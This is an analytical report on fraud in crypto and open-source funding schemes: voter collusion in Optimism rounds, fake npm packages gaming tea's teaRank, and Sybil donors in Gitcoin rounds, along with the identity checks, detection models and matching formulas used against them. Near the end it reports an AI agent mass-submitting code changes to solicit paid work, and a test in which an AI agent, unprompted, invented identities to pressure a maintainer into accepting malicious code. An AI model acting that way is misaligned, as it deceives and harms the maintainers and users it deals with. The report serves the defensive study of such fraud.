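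The paper therefore recommends rotating voters. Optimism did some of this anyway, since only 14 of the 24 badgeholders from round 1 qualified for round 2 through their earlier service. If those 14 had been chosen at random, a given pair would have had a 33% chance of both returning, too low to sustain the pact. But colluders are more likely than a random pair to be friends or colleagues, and they can return favours outside the vote.

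Mean and median voting have a different weakness if they ignore voters who give a project nothing. An opponent can then lower the project's result by giving it a tiny amount, which the paper calls a phantom vote. Adding five phantom votes to 20 real ones cuts a project's mean by a fifth. Counting voters who give nothing as zeros prevents this for the mean, but it could reduce many medians to zero, since most voters support only a few projects.

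The median can also fall much more suddenly than the mean. If four voters give a project nothing and four give it 100 tokens, the mean and the median are both 50. One more vote of zero reduces the mean to 44 and the median to 0. Round 3's median ignored zeros, which would have made phantom votes possible. Phantom votes would also have counted towards the quorum, so using them against a borderline project could have helped it qualify.

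The paper recommends quadratic voting, based mainly on 10,000 simulated rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. It scores each attack by how much it changes the allocation of money, with zero meaning no change. When projects colluded, quadratic voting scored about 0.25, compared with about 9,170 for the mean rule and about 9,230 for the median rule.

This comparison is unfair because the published formulas for the mean and the median have the attack reduce every vote outside the colluding group to almost nothing, including those of honest voters, while the formula for quadratic voting leaves honest votes unchanged. A score of around 9,200 is roughly what results if four of the 374 projects split the entire pool, which no small group of colluders could achieve under the mean. The proofs are sound evidence of weaknesses in each rule, but the simulated ranking provides little evidence about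 which rule is safest.

### Moving phantoms

Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, looked for a strategyproof voting rule, one under which no voter can gain by misstating their preferences. Assuming that voters want the final allocation to be as close as possible to their honest ballot, they found that none of the four rules Optimism used in rounds 1 to 4 is strategyproof.

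When the mean of the votes decides how money is divided, a voter can gain by exaggerating. For example, if one voter wants to divide the money 75–25 between two projects and another wants 0–100, the mean is 37.5–62.5. If the first voter asks for 100–0 instead, the mean becomes 50–50, which is closer to the 75–25 they wanted.

A median is harder to exploit, because a voter who is already above it cannot raise it by asking for more. But the medians of all the projects rarely add up to the whole budget, and scaling them to fit gives voters a reason to exaggerate again. The moving phantoms method, which other researchers proposed in 2019, avoids the scaling. For n voters, it adds n + 1 artificial votes, also called phantoms, to each project's real votes. These start at zero and rise towards 100% until the medians add up to exactly the budget. (They are part of the rule and have nothing to do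 with the phantom votes that an attacker might cast.)

In the version that Briman and colleagues recommend, the three artificial votes in the two-voter example stop at 0%, 50% and 100%. The first project's five votes are then 0, 0, 50, 75 and 100, and the second's are 0, 25, 50, 100 and 100. Both medians are 50, so each project gets half. If the first voter exaggerates and asks for 100–0 instead, both medians are still 50 and the split doesn't change.

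This answers the charge that voters can always profit by exaggerating, but it does not solve most of Optimism's problems. Strategyproofness means that a voter acting alone cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, but a group might still gain by coordinating. Briman and colleagues also do not consider deals and vote trading before the ballot. Their recommended version is not proportional. If two voters want to give everything to one project and a third wants to give everything to another, the third voter's project gets nothing.

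The practical gains were also modest. In simulations that combined artificial ballots with a simplified version of the round 4 data, the rule resisted bribery and outside control better than Optimism's earlier rules. On fairness and closeness to the ideal allocation, it often did not differ significantly from the median rules used in rounds 3 and 4. No voting rule helps a badgeholder judge in 90 seconds whether an applicant's numbers are meaningful.

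### How tea scored packages

Tea had no voters. Max Howell, who created Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, founded tea with Timothy Lewis to pay the maintainers of open-source packages. A package is code that other programs can install and build on, and a program that uses a package depends on it. Developers publish packages in registries. The JavaScript registry, npm, was by far the most common on tea.

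Each package got a score called teaRank, based on PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine someone who starts at a random package. At each step they either follow a link to something that package depends on or jump to another package at random. The score is the probability of finding them at a given package after many steps, so a package scores highly if many others depend on it, particularly if those others score highly too. As Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms*, reconstruct it, the scores satisfy

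v = (1 − d)Tv + dE

Here v is the list of scores, T describes the links and the chance that the walker stays put, d is the probability of a random jump, and E gives every package the same chance of being the destination. Tea kept its program and these settings secret, so the researchers tried many combinations. The closest matches had d at about 0.6 or higher, but they still differed from tea's scores by an average factor of 2.4.

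This scoring can be gamed because every new package starts with a small score and passes part of it to its dependencies. With d at 0.6 and no staying put, it passes on 40%. Someone who publishes 100 packages that depend only on one otherwise unused package multiplies that package's score by 41. Publishing is free, and each dependency takes one line of text.

Tea knew about this danger. It tracked how many packages depended on each one and how long the chains of dependencies grew, and it flagged anything that exceeded secret limits. But an attacker could stay below those limits by adding dependencies more slowly. To claim a package, its owner added a file called tea.yaml, containing a wallet address, to a page on GitHub. That page did not have to contain the package's code, and the package did not have to be open source.

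### The flood of fake packages

In February 2024, tea opened a trial in which participants earned points they expected to exchange for tokens. Some people immediately tried to claim other developers' work by proposing to add their own tea.yaml files to popular projects. Tea then tightened its proof of ownership. According to *What happened to tea* (2026), the number of new npm packages per day rose to more than seven times its normal level.

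Swierzy and colleagues found the scale of the attack when they looked up the packages with the highest teaRanks. Most had disappeared from npm or been replaced by a placeholder that npm uses for security reasons. Those with surviving records had thousands of dependent packages but fewer than ten downloads a week. Real software with that many dependents would have far more downloads.

The researchers then searched npm for recent packages that had joined tea and had fewer than ten versions. They classed a package as fake if it met any one of three conditions:

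- More than 95% of the packages it relied on, directly or indirectly, had appeared within four weeks of it.
- More than 80% of the packages that depended on it had over 100 dependencies each.
- Someone had removed it, or npm had replaced it with a security placeholder.

They also counted as fake any package that depended on a fake one, directly or indirectly. This gave 71,710 fakes, or 2% of all the packages listed on npm. They checked 100 of these at random by hand and found no mistakes, so they could be 95% confident that at most 3% of the 71,710 were genuine. The check does not show how many fakes they missed.

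Many of the fakes took almost no work to make. In the sample, 26 contained starter code generated by a common tool, 15 contained no JavaScript at all and 10 were copies of other packages. A person who opened the packages would probably have recognised most as fake, but teaRank used only the links between packages.

The fakes also distorted a measure that security researchers use to choose trustworthy packages. They made up 532 of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents. None were in the top 1,000 by direct and indirect dependents combined, which suggests that the main body of real software did not depend on them.

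In November 2025, several security companies reported much larger numbers. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes a search that combined fixed rules with AI to find tea.yaml files, copied or minimal code, predictable names and circular dependencies between packages. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* gives an earlier count about half as large.

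| Count | Reported | Packages | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 2024 | about 14,000 | Packages registered with tea in four registries |
| Sonatype | April 2024 | about 15,000 | npm |
| Research reported by DEVCLASS | August 2024 | about 620,000 | Estimated 70% of six months' new npm packages |
| Swierzy and colleagues | May 2025 | 71,710 | npm packages caught by their rules |
| Endor Labs | November 2025 | over 43,000 | One campaign, at least 11 accounts |
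| Earlier reports cited by SecurityWeek | November 2025 | about 80,000 | The same campaign, 18 accounts |
| AWS | November 2025 | over 150,000 | npm packages found in under three weeks |

These counts overlap, so they can't simply be added together. They also differ too much to show how fast the attack grew. The August 2024 estimate is more than eight times the later count by Swierzy and colleagues, who used cautious rules and worked after npm had deleted many of the fakes. AWS describes exponential growth, but its count is based on when it found the packages, not when they appeared on npm. Endor Labs traced the campaign back almost two years, so part of the jump in late 2025 probably reflects better detection.

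AWS and SecurityWeek also describe the packages as self-replicating, and SecurityWeek calls them a worm. But according to *What happened to tea*, the security company Socket found only automated publishing, not packages that spread by themselves. AWS agrees that the packages contained no overtly malicious code.

The attackers may have earned very little, though the amount is unclear. A developer who had flooded npm said the scheme had earned them nothing, according to Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 10000 packages to reward themselves with tea tokens*. Tea stopped distributing rewards for the affected period in November 2025. When its token began trading in June 2026, the price fell 75% in the first official hour, and some participants who had passed identity checks complained that they were not eligible for free tokens. The hope of a reward was still enough to cause the flood, and the registries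 had to clean up the packages.

### A fund that checks first

Swierzy and colleagues compare tea with the Sovereign Tech Fund, through which the German government supports widely used open-source software. The fund had €17 million to spend in 2024. Applicants answer 12 main questions about their software and the work they propose. The fund's technologists assess the answers, and outside experts review them. The process can take six months. The fund then pays for agreed work as the applicant completes it.

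An attacker who invents a project would have to fake a consistent set of evidence, including years of history and links from software that the reviewers already trust. Someone who impersonates a real project might pass the review, but could not complete the work without access to the code. Swierzy and colleagues conclude that the risk of fraud is low if the review is thorough.

They are less convincing about the maintainer of an important project who exaggerates its costs. They consider this unlikely, partly because it doesn't fit maintainers' usual motives, which is a judgment about character rather than a safeguard. Their case against tea rests on an actual attack, but their whole assessment of the fund rests on reasoning, since nobody tested it with false applications and it publishes few details of its reviews.

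The fund also has an easier job, because it can spend months on an application, while tea tried to reward tens of thousands of packages continuously. Optimism's third round had human judges too, and they were overwhelmed. The fund's strength seems to come from giving reviewers enough time and withholding money until the work is done.

Swierzy and colleagues see no way to prevent fraud at tea as long as any of the metrics they studied directly determines payments. All of them can be faked, some more easily than others. Anyone can invent the dates of past code changes or automate downloads. GitHub stars are harder to fake because each one needs an account, but sellers offer them for €0.08 each. GitHub tends to remove these within a month, while stars from more convincing accounts cost €0.80 each.

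Their suggestions include tying scores to real people's identities and starting from a set of projects known to be genuine. The second has some theoretical support. Swierzy and colleagues cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation score can resist fake identities if it treats every member of a network alike. A score can resist them if it is measured from a chosen, trusted starting point.

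Optimism's Season 7 algorithms for developer tools partly did this by tracing trust from recognised applications, but they also counted GitHub stars. At the prices Swierzy and colleagues report, 1,000 of the more durable bought stars would cost €800.

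## Can fake donors be kept out or detected?

Gitcoin has used both prevention and detection against fake donors. For prevention, it requires people to spend money or effort on each identity before they can use it to influence a round. For detection, it lets everyone donate, then looks for accounts that behave like fakes and stops counting them.

### What an attack costs when accounts are free

*Concave is the New Linear* shows how cheap an attack can be without either defence. It takes the ten most recent completed votes at each of five crypto organisations, as of April 2026, and calculates what an attacker would have had to spend to match all the honest votes. The costs are averages from simulations.

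| Organisation | One vote per token | Square-root voting | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times |

Suppose it costs c tokens in fees to fund a new wallet and vote from it. A wallet holding w tokens then costs w + c and casts √w votes. The attacker gets the most votes per token, √w/(w + c), when w equals c, so half the budget goes on fees and half stays in the wallets. If the total budget is a, the attacker gets a/(2√c) votes. Doubling the budget doubles the attacker's votes, while an honest voter with one wallet would get only 41% more.

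Doubling the fees makes the attack only 41% more expensive. The attacker keeps the tokens in the wallets, so they could recover about half of the $74,900 if the token's price holds. A fee that rose with each extra wallet could stop the splitting, but the organiser would have to know which wallets had the same owner.

The simulations assume that honest voters don't respond to the attack by turning out in greater numbers. They also concern votes, not donations. But an attacker in a quadratic funding round has an easier task in one respect, because they can profit without outvoting everyone else.

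### Putting a price on an identity

Early on, Gitcoin used a trust bonus to guard against fake donors. Donors could verify themselves by linking accounts from services such as GitHub and Google, or by joining BrightID, which checks people through their social connections. An unverified donor's effect on the matching pool counted at 50%, and verification could raise this to 150%.

A discount of this size barely hinders someone who can create accounts for free. If 100 accounts give $1 each to one project, the project qualifies for $9,900 in matching at full weight and $4,950 at half weight, before Gitcoin scales the amounts to fit the pool. The attacker can make up the difference with 42 more accounts that each give $1.

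*Knowledge Transfer*, a post by a departing Gitcoin leader, proposed replacing the bonus with the cost of forgery, the dollar cost of faking a donor's identity. In its example, a Twitter account costs $0.10 to fake, a BrightID verification $10, and an entry in Proof of Humanity, a registry of real people, $100. An identity with all three would cost $110.10 to fake, so Gitcoin could safely let that donor direct up to $110.10 in matching.

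The limit on matching is essential because the return on each fake account rises with the number of accounts. Without a limit, and with claims at 20 times the pool, an attacker who gives $10 from each account needs 222 of these $110.10 identities to cover their cost, and every identity beyond that is profitable. A fixed price per identity therefore deters small attackers more than large ones. It can also exclude honest people, and *Knowledge Transfer* warns that a system where only the rich can afford identities would be dystopian.

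Adding up the prices also assumes that an attacker pays each one in full for every identity. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where several identities can share a resource, such as a phone number. Suppose a number costs $1 and can verify five accounts, and each account has $0.10 of other costs. An organiser who assumes one number per account would estimate that 100 accounts cost $110, but the attacker needs only 20 numbers and pays $30. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues find that such estimates are 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. A platform can fix this by limiting how many accounts each number can verify.

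That limit doesn't stop the same number from verifying accounts on other platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* quotes a researcher who says that one SIM card can be used on hundreds of platforms. A donor who proves their identity with X, LinkedIn and Facebook accounts may have verified all three with one SIM card, in which case the accounts aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

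The Cambridge researchers tracked what sellers charged to verify a fake account by text message in the year to July 2025. The average price was $0.10 for X, the same as the example price for Twitter in *Knowledge Transfer*, and $0.11 for LinkedIn. Prices varied much more by country than by platform, averaging $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. At the lower rate, a working account costs about five times the listed price, which is still not much. But the account comes without friends, posts or a history.

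### Combining weak proofs

Passport, which Gitcoin launched in round 14, tries to make identities harder to fake by combining many such proofs, called stamps, into a score. Nearly 15,000 people set one up during that round. *Closing the gap*, an analysis of the results, found that many fake donors had higher trust scores than real ones. Most real donors hadn't bothered to collect stamps, while fake donors had a financial reason to.

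In round 15, 20,055 donors used Passport, and 87% of them scored high enough for Gitcoin to boost their donations. Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* shows that many of the accounts linked to these Passports had little activity. Almost every Passport included a Twitter account, but fewer than half of these had more than ten tweets. Every user had a GitHub account, but fewer than a tenth had five or more code repositories. Many of these people could have been attackers who bought the cheapest accounts that qualified, or honest donors who didn't know that more would help.

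The trust bonus correlated only weakly with whether Gitcoin's detection system flagged someone. Of the accounts that Gitcoin removed, 58% had Passports. These roughly 5,300 accounts made up just over a quarter of all Passport users, but it is hard to judge Passport from that share without the removal rate for donors who had no Passport. The weak correlation is better evidence that Passport didn't work well on its own, although the flags were sometimes wrong.

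Gitcoin also found that newcomers resembled crude fake accounts and experienced users resembled sophisticated ones. To tell newcomers from airdrop farmers, it proposed checking how many other accounts shared a donor's internet address and how closely the donor's donations matched other people's. The address test may be partly circular, because Gitcoin had already assumed that farmers would have duplicate addresses when it sorted donors into groups. People who had staked (locked up) Gitcoin's own token looked especially honest, but they had done so before staking raised anyone's score. Gitcoin expected that attackers might start staking once it did.

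Later rounds used a minimum score instead of a sliding bonus. According to Gitcoin's *Building Sybil Resistance using Cost of Forgery*, donors in its Beta Round needed 15 points to qualify for matching. By November 2023 the default threshold was 20. Gitcoin (2023) weighted the stamps by comparing those held by known fakes with those held by known humans, and acknowledged that some fakes would still reach 20.

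Passport left Gitcoin in 2024 and is now called Human Passport. Its *Passport Stamp Weights* lists the points for each credential after an update in January 2026. A convincing history of activity on Ethereum is worth 22.5 points, enough to pass on its own. A government ID is worth 16, biometrics and a GitHub account 6 each, and a phone number 1.5. Someone with no wallet history can pass with an ID and biometrics, or without an ID by combining biometrics with GitHub, an email proof, the chat service Discord and the games platform Steam, for 21.6 points.

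These weights change as attackers adapt and services decline. In round 14, the combination of proofs that gave the highest trust score included BrightID and an ENS name, a readable name for a wallet. An ENS name is now worth 0.2 points, and Human Passport's *Stamp re-weight* (2026) retired the BrightID stamp because of low activity and recurring verification problems.

### Looking for fakes after they donate

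Gitcoin began developing its detection system with BlockScience in round 7. Human reviewers labelled a sample of accounts as fake or genuine, and fixed rules caught obvious patterns. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classified the remaining accounts.

One useful signal was a group of account names that differed by only a few characters, which suggested that a script had generated them. Another was the similarity between two donors' choices of projects, which Gitcoin measured by counting the projects that only one of them had supported. Gitcoin could also adjust how readily the classifier flagged accounts. Bernardineli calls this setting "aggressiveness" and reports that it was 30% in round 12.

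By its own estimate, Gitcoin flagged far too many accounts in round 14, but the cut in human evaluations can't be the only reason, as its record over four rounds shows:

| Round | Human evaluations | Cost of evaluations | Flagged accounts as a share of estimated fakes (95% interval) | Share of flags from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1,400 | $1,750 | 83% (57–147%) | 40% |
| 12 | 6,000 | $26,350 | 170% (118–249%) | 49% |
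| 13 | 12,000 | $17,050 | 84% | 3% |
| 14 | 3,000 | $3,000 | 162% (143–187%) | 58% |

Gitcoin's explanation was that the classifier had become biased towards the fixed rules. It blamed a combination of fewer human evaluations, more fake donors and more accounts that the rules had flagged. The rules produced about as many flags as the reviewers in round 13, but more than nine times as many as the reviewers in round 14.

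The classifier's training examples may explain this. Reviewers judged about 24% of the accounts they checked in round 14 to be fake, close to the 22% estimated for all donors. The rules flagged 93% of the accounts they covered, because Gitcoin had designed them to catch obvious fakes. If the classifier was trained equally on both groups, about 73% of its examples were fakes. A classifier trained on such a sample tends to label too many accounts as fake unless someone corrects for the imbalance.

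Round 12 may not be a real counterexample, although Gitcoin seems to have over-flagged by even more in that round, with twice as many evaluations. The 170% ratio for the round uses the lower of two estimates, which leaves out the accounts that Gitcoin had cut off by hand. If the flagged accounts include them, the higher estimate is the right comparison, and the ratio falls to about 106%. Round 14 may therefore be the only clear case of over-flagging.

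Wrong flags were a serious problem for honest donors. If Gitcoin's estimate of the number of fakes was right, at least 6,157 flags were wrong, which is 38% of all flags and about 18% of all real donors. The true number would be higher if the process also missed some fakes. Gitcoin estimated that doing fewer evaluations saved $10,000–15,000, and complained that nobody had rigorously justified the cut. It still thought the errors probably hadn't materially changed the round's results.

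### Who gets shut out

Gitcoin's fraud team used an example with 100 participants, 20 of them fake, to argue for detection over prevention. Under prevention, 20 participants complete every verification, another 20 complete some, and the other 60 can't take part. Even if all 40 who remain are real, the system has excluded half of the 80 real people and given another quarter only partial influence.

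Under detection, all 80 real people and 20 fakes take part, and the detector flags 15 accounts. Thirteen are fakes and two belong to real people, which leaves 78 real people and seven fakes. Gitcoin asked which system comes closer to giving power to the many instead of the wealthy.

The example makes detection look better than it was in the round it accompanied. Round 14's rates would give about 22 fakes and 36 flagged accounts per 100 participants. Even a system that caught every fake would have flagged 14 real people, compared with two in the example. This still excludes far fewer people than the imagined prevention system. But the fraud team was comparing its own work with a strict version of prevention, and the trust bonus it actually used didn't shut anyone out. The number of remaining participants is also an incomplete measure of success, because the harm that seven missed fakes do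 depends on where they donate.

### Scoring a wallet's history

Since 2024, Gitcoin has largely replaced this process with a model that scores donors' wallets from 0 to 100. According to Human Passport's *Guide to Model-Based Detection*, the model analyses a wallet's past transactions on Ethereum and five cheaper networks. A high score means the wallet looks more like those of verified humans than those of known fakes. Donors with enough history don't have to do anything, and those with too little can collect stamps instead. The method is partly detection and partly prevention, because it looks for suspicious behaviour before the money is divided.

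Joel_m and umarkhaneth's *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* explains that no version of quadratic funding can completely resist fake identities using only donation data. Gitcoin therefore paired the wallet model with its new matching formula. Gitcoin's *Passport’s Model Based Detection* estimates that the two together distributed matching funds with "20% higher efficacy" in round 20, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the formula's.

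In round 24, Giveth (2025) let donors qualify with a model score above 50 or a stamp score above 15. The stamp threshold was lower than the recommended 20, which made it easier for both newcomers and attackers to qualify. Some fake donors still passed, so the matching formula may have done more than the identity check to keep them from affecting the payments.

*Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) describes a similar method, a model that finds 92% of the fake addresses in its data. Its most useful signals include when an address first received money for fees, first made a transaction and first took part in an airdrop. Fake addresses tend to do each of these things at about the same time as each other, and to hold only slightly more than the minimum balance needed to qualify. An attacker who knew this could spread the transactions over several months and vary the balances.

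A newer method can link fake accounts even if they never pay each other. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) turns each account's transactions into a sequence of symbols and tests whether two sequences compress much better together than separately. If they do, the accounts behave alike and may run on the same program. The method still found groups made up mostly of fakes when it compared later behaviour with earlier behaviour, but it missed more of them. Human Passport keeps the exact criteria of its model secret, which probably slows attackers but prevents outsiders from checking its error rate.

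### Do AI agents make identities cheaper?

These detectors work largely because scripts make accounts behave alike. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that AI agents with their own memories and personalities could pursue a shared goal without looking similar. This is a prediction, but *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) provides some experimental support. It finds that even small models can keep up a consistent style and point of view through long exchanges. Anyone can run such models on their own hardware without an AI company's permission.

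AI agents can also build a record of real work. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an agent called Kai Gritun that opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had proposed 103 code changes to 95 repositories, and several important projects had accepted some of them. It then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of its competence. Although the agent wasn't seeking matching funds, few of the Passport users in round 15 could have shown as much activity on GitHub.

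GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that maintainers of OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, saw people copy other contributors' proposed changes to earn badges for accepted work. One maintainer quoted there had treated those badges as a sign of trust. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security test that July in which an AI agent invented several identities without being told to. The agent used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code, but a human refused it.

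*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines registries where AI agents receive reviews and new identities are free. On the Base network, 770 reviews declared a proof of payment. The study flagged 713 of them (92.6%) as coming from fake identities, the same rate as for reviews with no evidence of any interaction. Reviewers supplied the proofs themselves, so the proofs made a fake review look more credible without making it harder to produce.

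None of this work measures what it costs to forge a 20-point Passport, with or without AI. AI probably lowers the cost of some stamps much more than others. An agent can write posts, contribute code and make irregular transactions over several months, all of which used to take a person's time. It can't make a SIM card or a government ID cheaper, and it still has to pay transaction fees and lock up money for staking. The empty social media accounts that many donors used in round 15 already cost very little. So AI agents will probably lower the cost of the more demanding proofs the most, such as an active GitHub account or a varied wallet history. Passport relies on those proofs because empty accounts are so easy to buy.

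If forging an identity becomes too expensive, an attacker can pay a real person for the use of theirs. That person may have a genuine ID, a long wallet history and a perfect score. *Knowledge Transfer* therefore adds the cost of bribery to the cost of forgery when it calculates how much money a round can safely distribute, but it leaves bribery itself to later research.

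## Can a different formula or a secret ballot make collusion unprofitable?

An identity check can show that 100 donors are 100 people, but not that they decided separately. Quadratic funding overpays projects whose donors coordinate, whether they planned to collude or coordinate naturally because they know each other. In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue that there is no mathematical difference between the two.

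The original proof shows why. Donors stop giving when the values they place on the project's last dollar add up to one dollar. Suppose ten donors are friends, and each cares about every other friend's benefit half as much as their own. Each person's benefit then counts 5.5 times in that sum, once in their own valuation and half a time in each of the nine friends' valuations. Donors still stop when the sum is one dollar, but the last dollar then benefits the group by only about 18 cents. Nobody has cheated, but the project gets too much money, and in a round with a fixed pool the excess comes from other projects.

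Gitcoin has tried two defences that organisers can use against collusion. One is to change the formula so that it pays less for donors who behave alike. The other is to hide the donations so that colluders can't check whether their partners kept the deal.

### Paying for pairs of donors

Multiplying out the quadratic funding formula shows that the match is a sum over pairs of donors. Two donors who give c₁ and c₂ to a project add 2√(c₁c₂) to its match. In the earlier example of four donors who give $25 each, the six pairs add $50 each, for a match of $300.

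Pairwise-bounded matching, which Buterin proposed in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, multiplies each pair's contribution by a coefficient:

k = M / (M + T)

T measures how much the two donors agree. For every project that both support, the organiser takes the square root of the product of their donations, then adds up the results. M is a dollar amount that the organiser chooses. A pair with little in common has a k close to 1, and a pair whose T equals M has a k of one half.

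Across all projects, a pair can therefore claim 2MT/(M + T), which is always less than 2M. If M is $10, the two colluders who gave $500,000 each to a fake project can claim just under $20, compared with $1 million under the ordinary formula. A group of n colluders can claim at most n(n − 1)M.

This limit is much weaker against many small accounts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. For 100 accounts, the limit is $99,000. If each account gives $1, T is only $1 for every pair, and the match falls from $9,900 to $9,000. A smaller M would reduce this match further, but it would also reduce matches for honest donors. Buterin suggested combining this limit with identity checks by giving a smaller M to accounts with weaker proof of identity.

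Gitcoin used the bound in round 7, and its data scientist Frank Chen later compared the results with those of the ordinary formula. The bound reduced more projects' matches than it increased, but no reduction exceeded about $100. The largest differences were in about 15 of the 99 technology grants that received matching. Matches changed little for projects with an average donation below about $50, as expected from the formula. The typical donation in round 12 was about $2, so the bound probably did little against the fake donors who arrived in 2021.

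dwddao and colleagues credit pairwise bounding with a 20–30% reduction in "dominance", but they don't define the term or say which rounds they mean.

### Counting groups instead of people

Gitcoin's newer formula, connection-oriented cluster matching, rewards agreement between different groups of donors. Miller, Weyl and Kanich describe how it works in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025). One of them worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the formula.

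Gitcoin treats the donors to each project as a group. Someone who gives $10 to each of two projects belongs half to one group and half to the other. To find a project's match, the organiser follows these steps:

1. Take any two groups and leave out everyone who belongs to both.
2. For each group, add up what its remaining members gave to the project, multiplying each donation by the donor's share of membership in that group.
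3. Multiply the two sums and take the square root.
4. Repeat this for every pair of groups, count each pair twice, and add up the results.

Suppose eight donors each give $10 to each of two projects, and the matching pool is $1,000. The first four donors support A and C. The other four support B, and two of them also support C while the other two support D.

| Project | Donors | Ordinary formula | Pairwise-bounded, M = $10 | Cluster matching |
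|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $214 | $176 | $0 |
| B | 4 | $214 | $235 | $414 |
| C | 6 | $536 | $559 | $586 |
| D | 2 | $36 | $29 | $0 |

A and B have the same number of donors and raised the same amount. Two of B's donors belong to C's group and two to D's. The two donors from each group gave B a total of $20, which counts as $10 because they belong only half to that group. B's claim is twice the square root of 10 × 10, or $20, because the formula counts the pair of groups twice. A's claim is zero because its four donors all belong to exactly the same groups. C's claim is $28.28, and the pool is large enough to pay both B and C.

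Project D also gets nothing, although its two donors may be honest. Donors who support only one project add nothing to its match either, because the formula uses donations to other projects as evidence that donors are independent.

This rule would have stopped the crude attack on behalf of Crypto Babes Club. The 207 wallets used in it donated to nothing else, so the project's claim would have been zero.

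An attacker can disguise the wallets by donating to other projects, but this is expensive. Suppose each of 100 accounts gives $1 to the attacker's project and $1 to one of ten others, spread evenly. The donations to other projects cost the attacker $100, and the attacker's claim is $450, compared with $9,900 under the ordinary formula. Spreading the same $200 over 1,000 accounts also gives a claim of $450. Once the attacker has one account for each of the other projects, splitting the money among more accounts doesn't raise the claim.

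The formula also works against the simplest pacts between founders. Two founders who back each other belong to the same two groups, so their donations earn no match. The same is true of Pasquini's ring of 25 founders who all fund each other's projects.

But a ring can rearrange its donations. Suppose each of three founders gives $50 to their own project and $50 to the next founder's, with the third giving to the first. Each project now has two donors whose other donations go to different projects, and it can claim $50, half of what it could claim under the ordinary formula. umarkhaneth and Joel point out in *Analyzing MACI in Zuzalu’s Second Set of QF Rounds* that colluders who diversify their donations also help the other projects they support, but this doesn't deter the ring here because it owns those projects.

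These calculations use the published formula. Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* describes a more elaborate version for round 20, which also accounts for indirect connections between donors and projects. That version might discount the circle more heavily.

### Why donation data can't be enough

Joel_m and umarkhaneth prove that if a matching formula uses only donations, someone can sometimes gain by splitting their donations between several fake accounts.

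Donations from two real donors, Alice and Bob, could just as well come from two accounts that belong to one person, Charlie. If Charlie can't gain by splitting his donation, Alice and Bob together can't direct more matching than he would by giving the same total from one account. We can therefore replace them with Charlie without reducing the match, then combine Charlie with the next donor, and continue until one donor remains. A single donor gets no match under quadratic funding, so a fully resistant formula would never pay any match.

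Cluster matching avoids this only because it is partly vulnerable. The attacker with 100 accounts gained by using them, since a single account would have claimed nothing. Cluster matching also loses some of quadratic funding's appeal, because under the published formula 1,000 small donors count for no more than 100 larger ones if both groups give the same total in the same pattern.

### What Gitcoin's tests found

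Before round 20, in spring 2024, Joel_m and umarkhaneth simulated attacks on data from an earlier technology round for Zuzalu, a community that organises temporary gatherings. The round had just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they replaced each of the ten largest donors with between 5 and 100 fake accounts and split that donor's money among them. Even with 100 fake accounts per donor, or 1,000 in total, no project gained more than 0.2 percentage points of the funding under cluster matching, while the ordinary formula was much more vulnerable.

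This is good evidence that the formula resists simple attacks. If every fake account copies the original donor's donation pattern, the published formula gives exactly the same result as before, however many accounts there are. A more sophisticated attacker would give each account a different pattern or add new money. Joel_m and umarkhaneth tried many strategies but warned that others might work better.

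They also recalculated the results of round 19, in late 2023. Compared with the ordinary formula and Passport stamps, cluster matching alone moved about $180,000 of matching money, more than twice the roughly $82,000 moved by the model that scores wallet histories. Using both moved about $227,000.

To check whether these large changes were improvements, a Gitcoin team member rated each project's legitimacy from 1 to 5. Money moved from projects with low ratings to those with high ratings. Joel_m and umarkhaneth call these ratings "hand-wavey". One insider's opinion is weak evidence, particularly as Gitcoin doesn't say whether this person knew the results when rating the projects.

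Gitcoin then used both defences in Round 20 for its four open-source pools, which distributed $1 million among 327 projects. Across the round, the wallet model excluded 42% of wallets, which had given 23% of the donations. Money moved from the most popular projects towards smaller ones, which Gitcoin describes as an unintended side effect of the formula. Nobody knows how many attacks the formula stopped, because there was no list of real colluders to check the results against.

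Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin rounds, and all of them thought the new formula distributed money better. Of the 38 rounds since late 2023, 32 used cluster matching, either alone or blended with the ordinary formula. Miller and colleagues put the total for those rounds at around $4 million. Gitcoin had reported $5.5 million in October 2024, and the difference is unexplained.

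In their own simulations, cluster matching also produced more benefit for society than the ordinary formula. But the simulated donors were honest people who cared about each other, so the result is only weak evidence of how cluster matching would handle deliberate attacks.

An earlier version of the formula had a stronger guarantee: if a known group of people all gave more, the match could grow only with the square root of the increase. It did this by taking an extra square root of a donation whenever the groups overlapped. Real donors' groups overlapped so much that this applied to nearly every donation, and projects ended up with almost equal amounts. Gitcoin abandoned that version and lost the guarantee.

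### The cost to close communities

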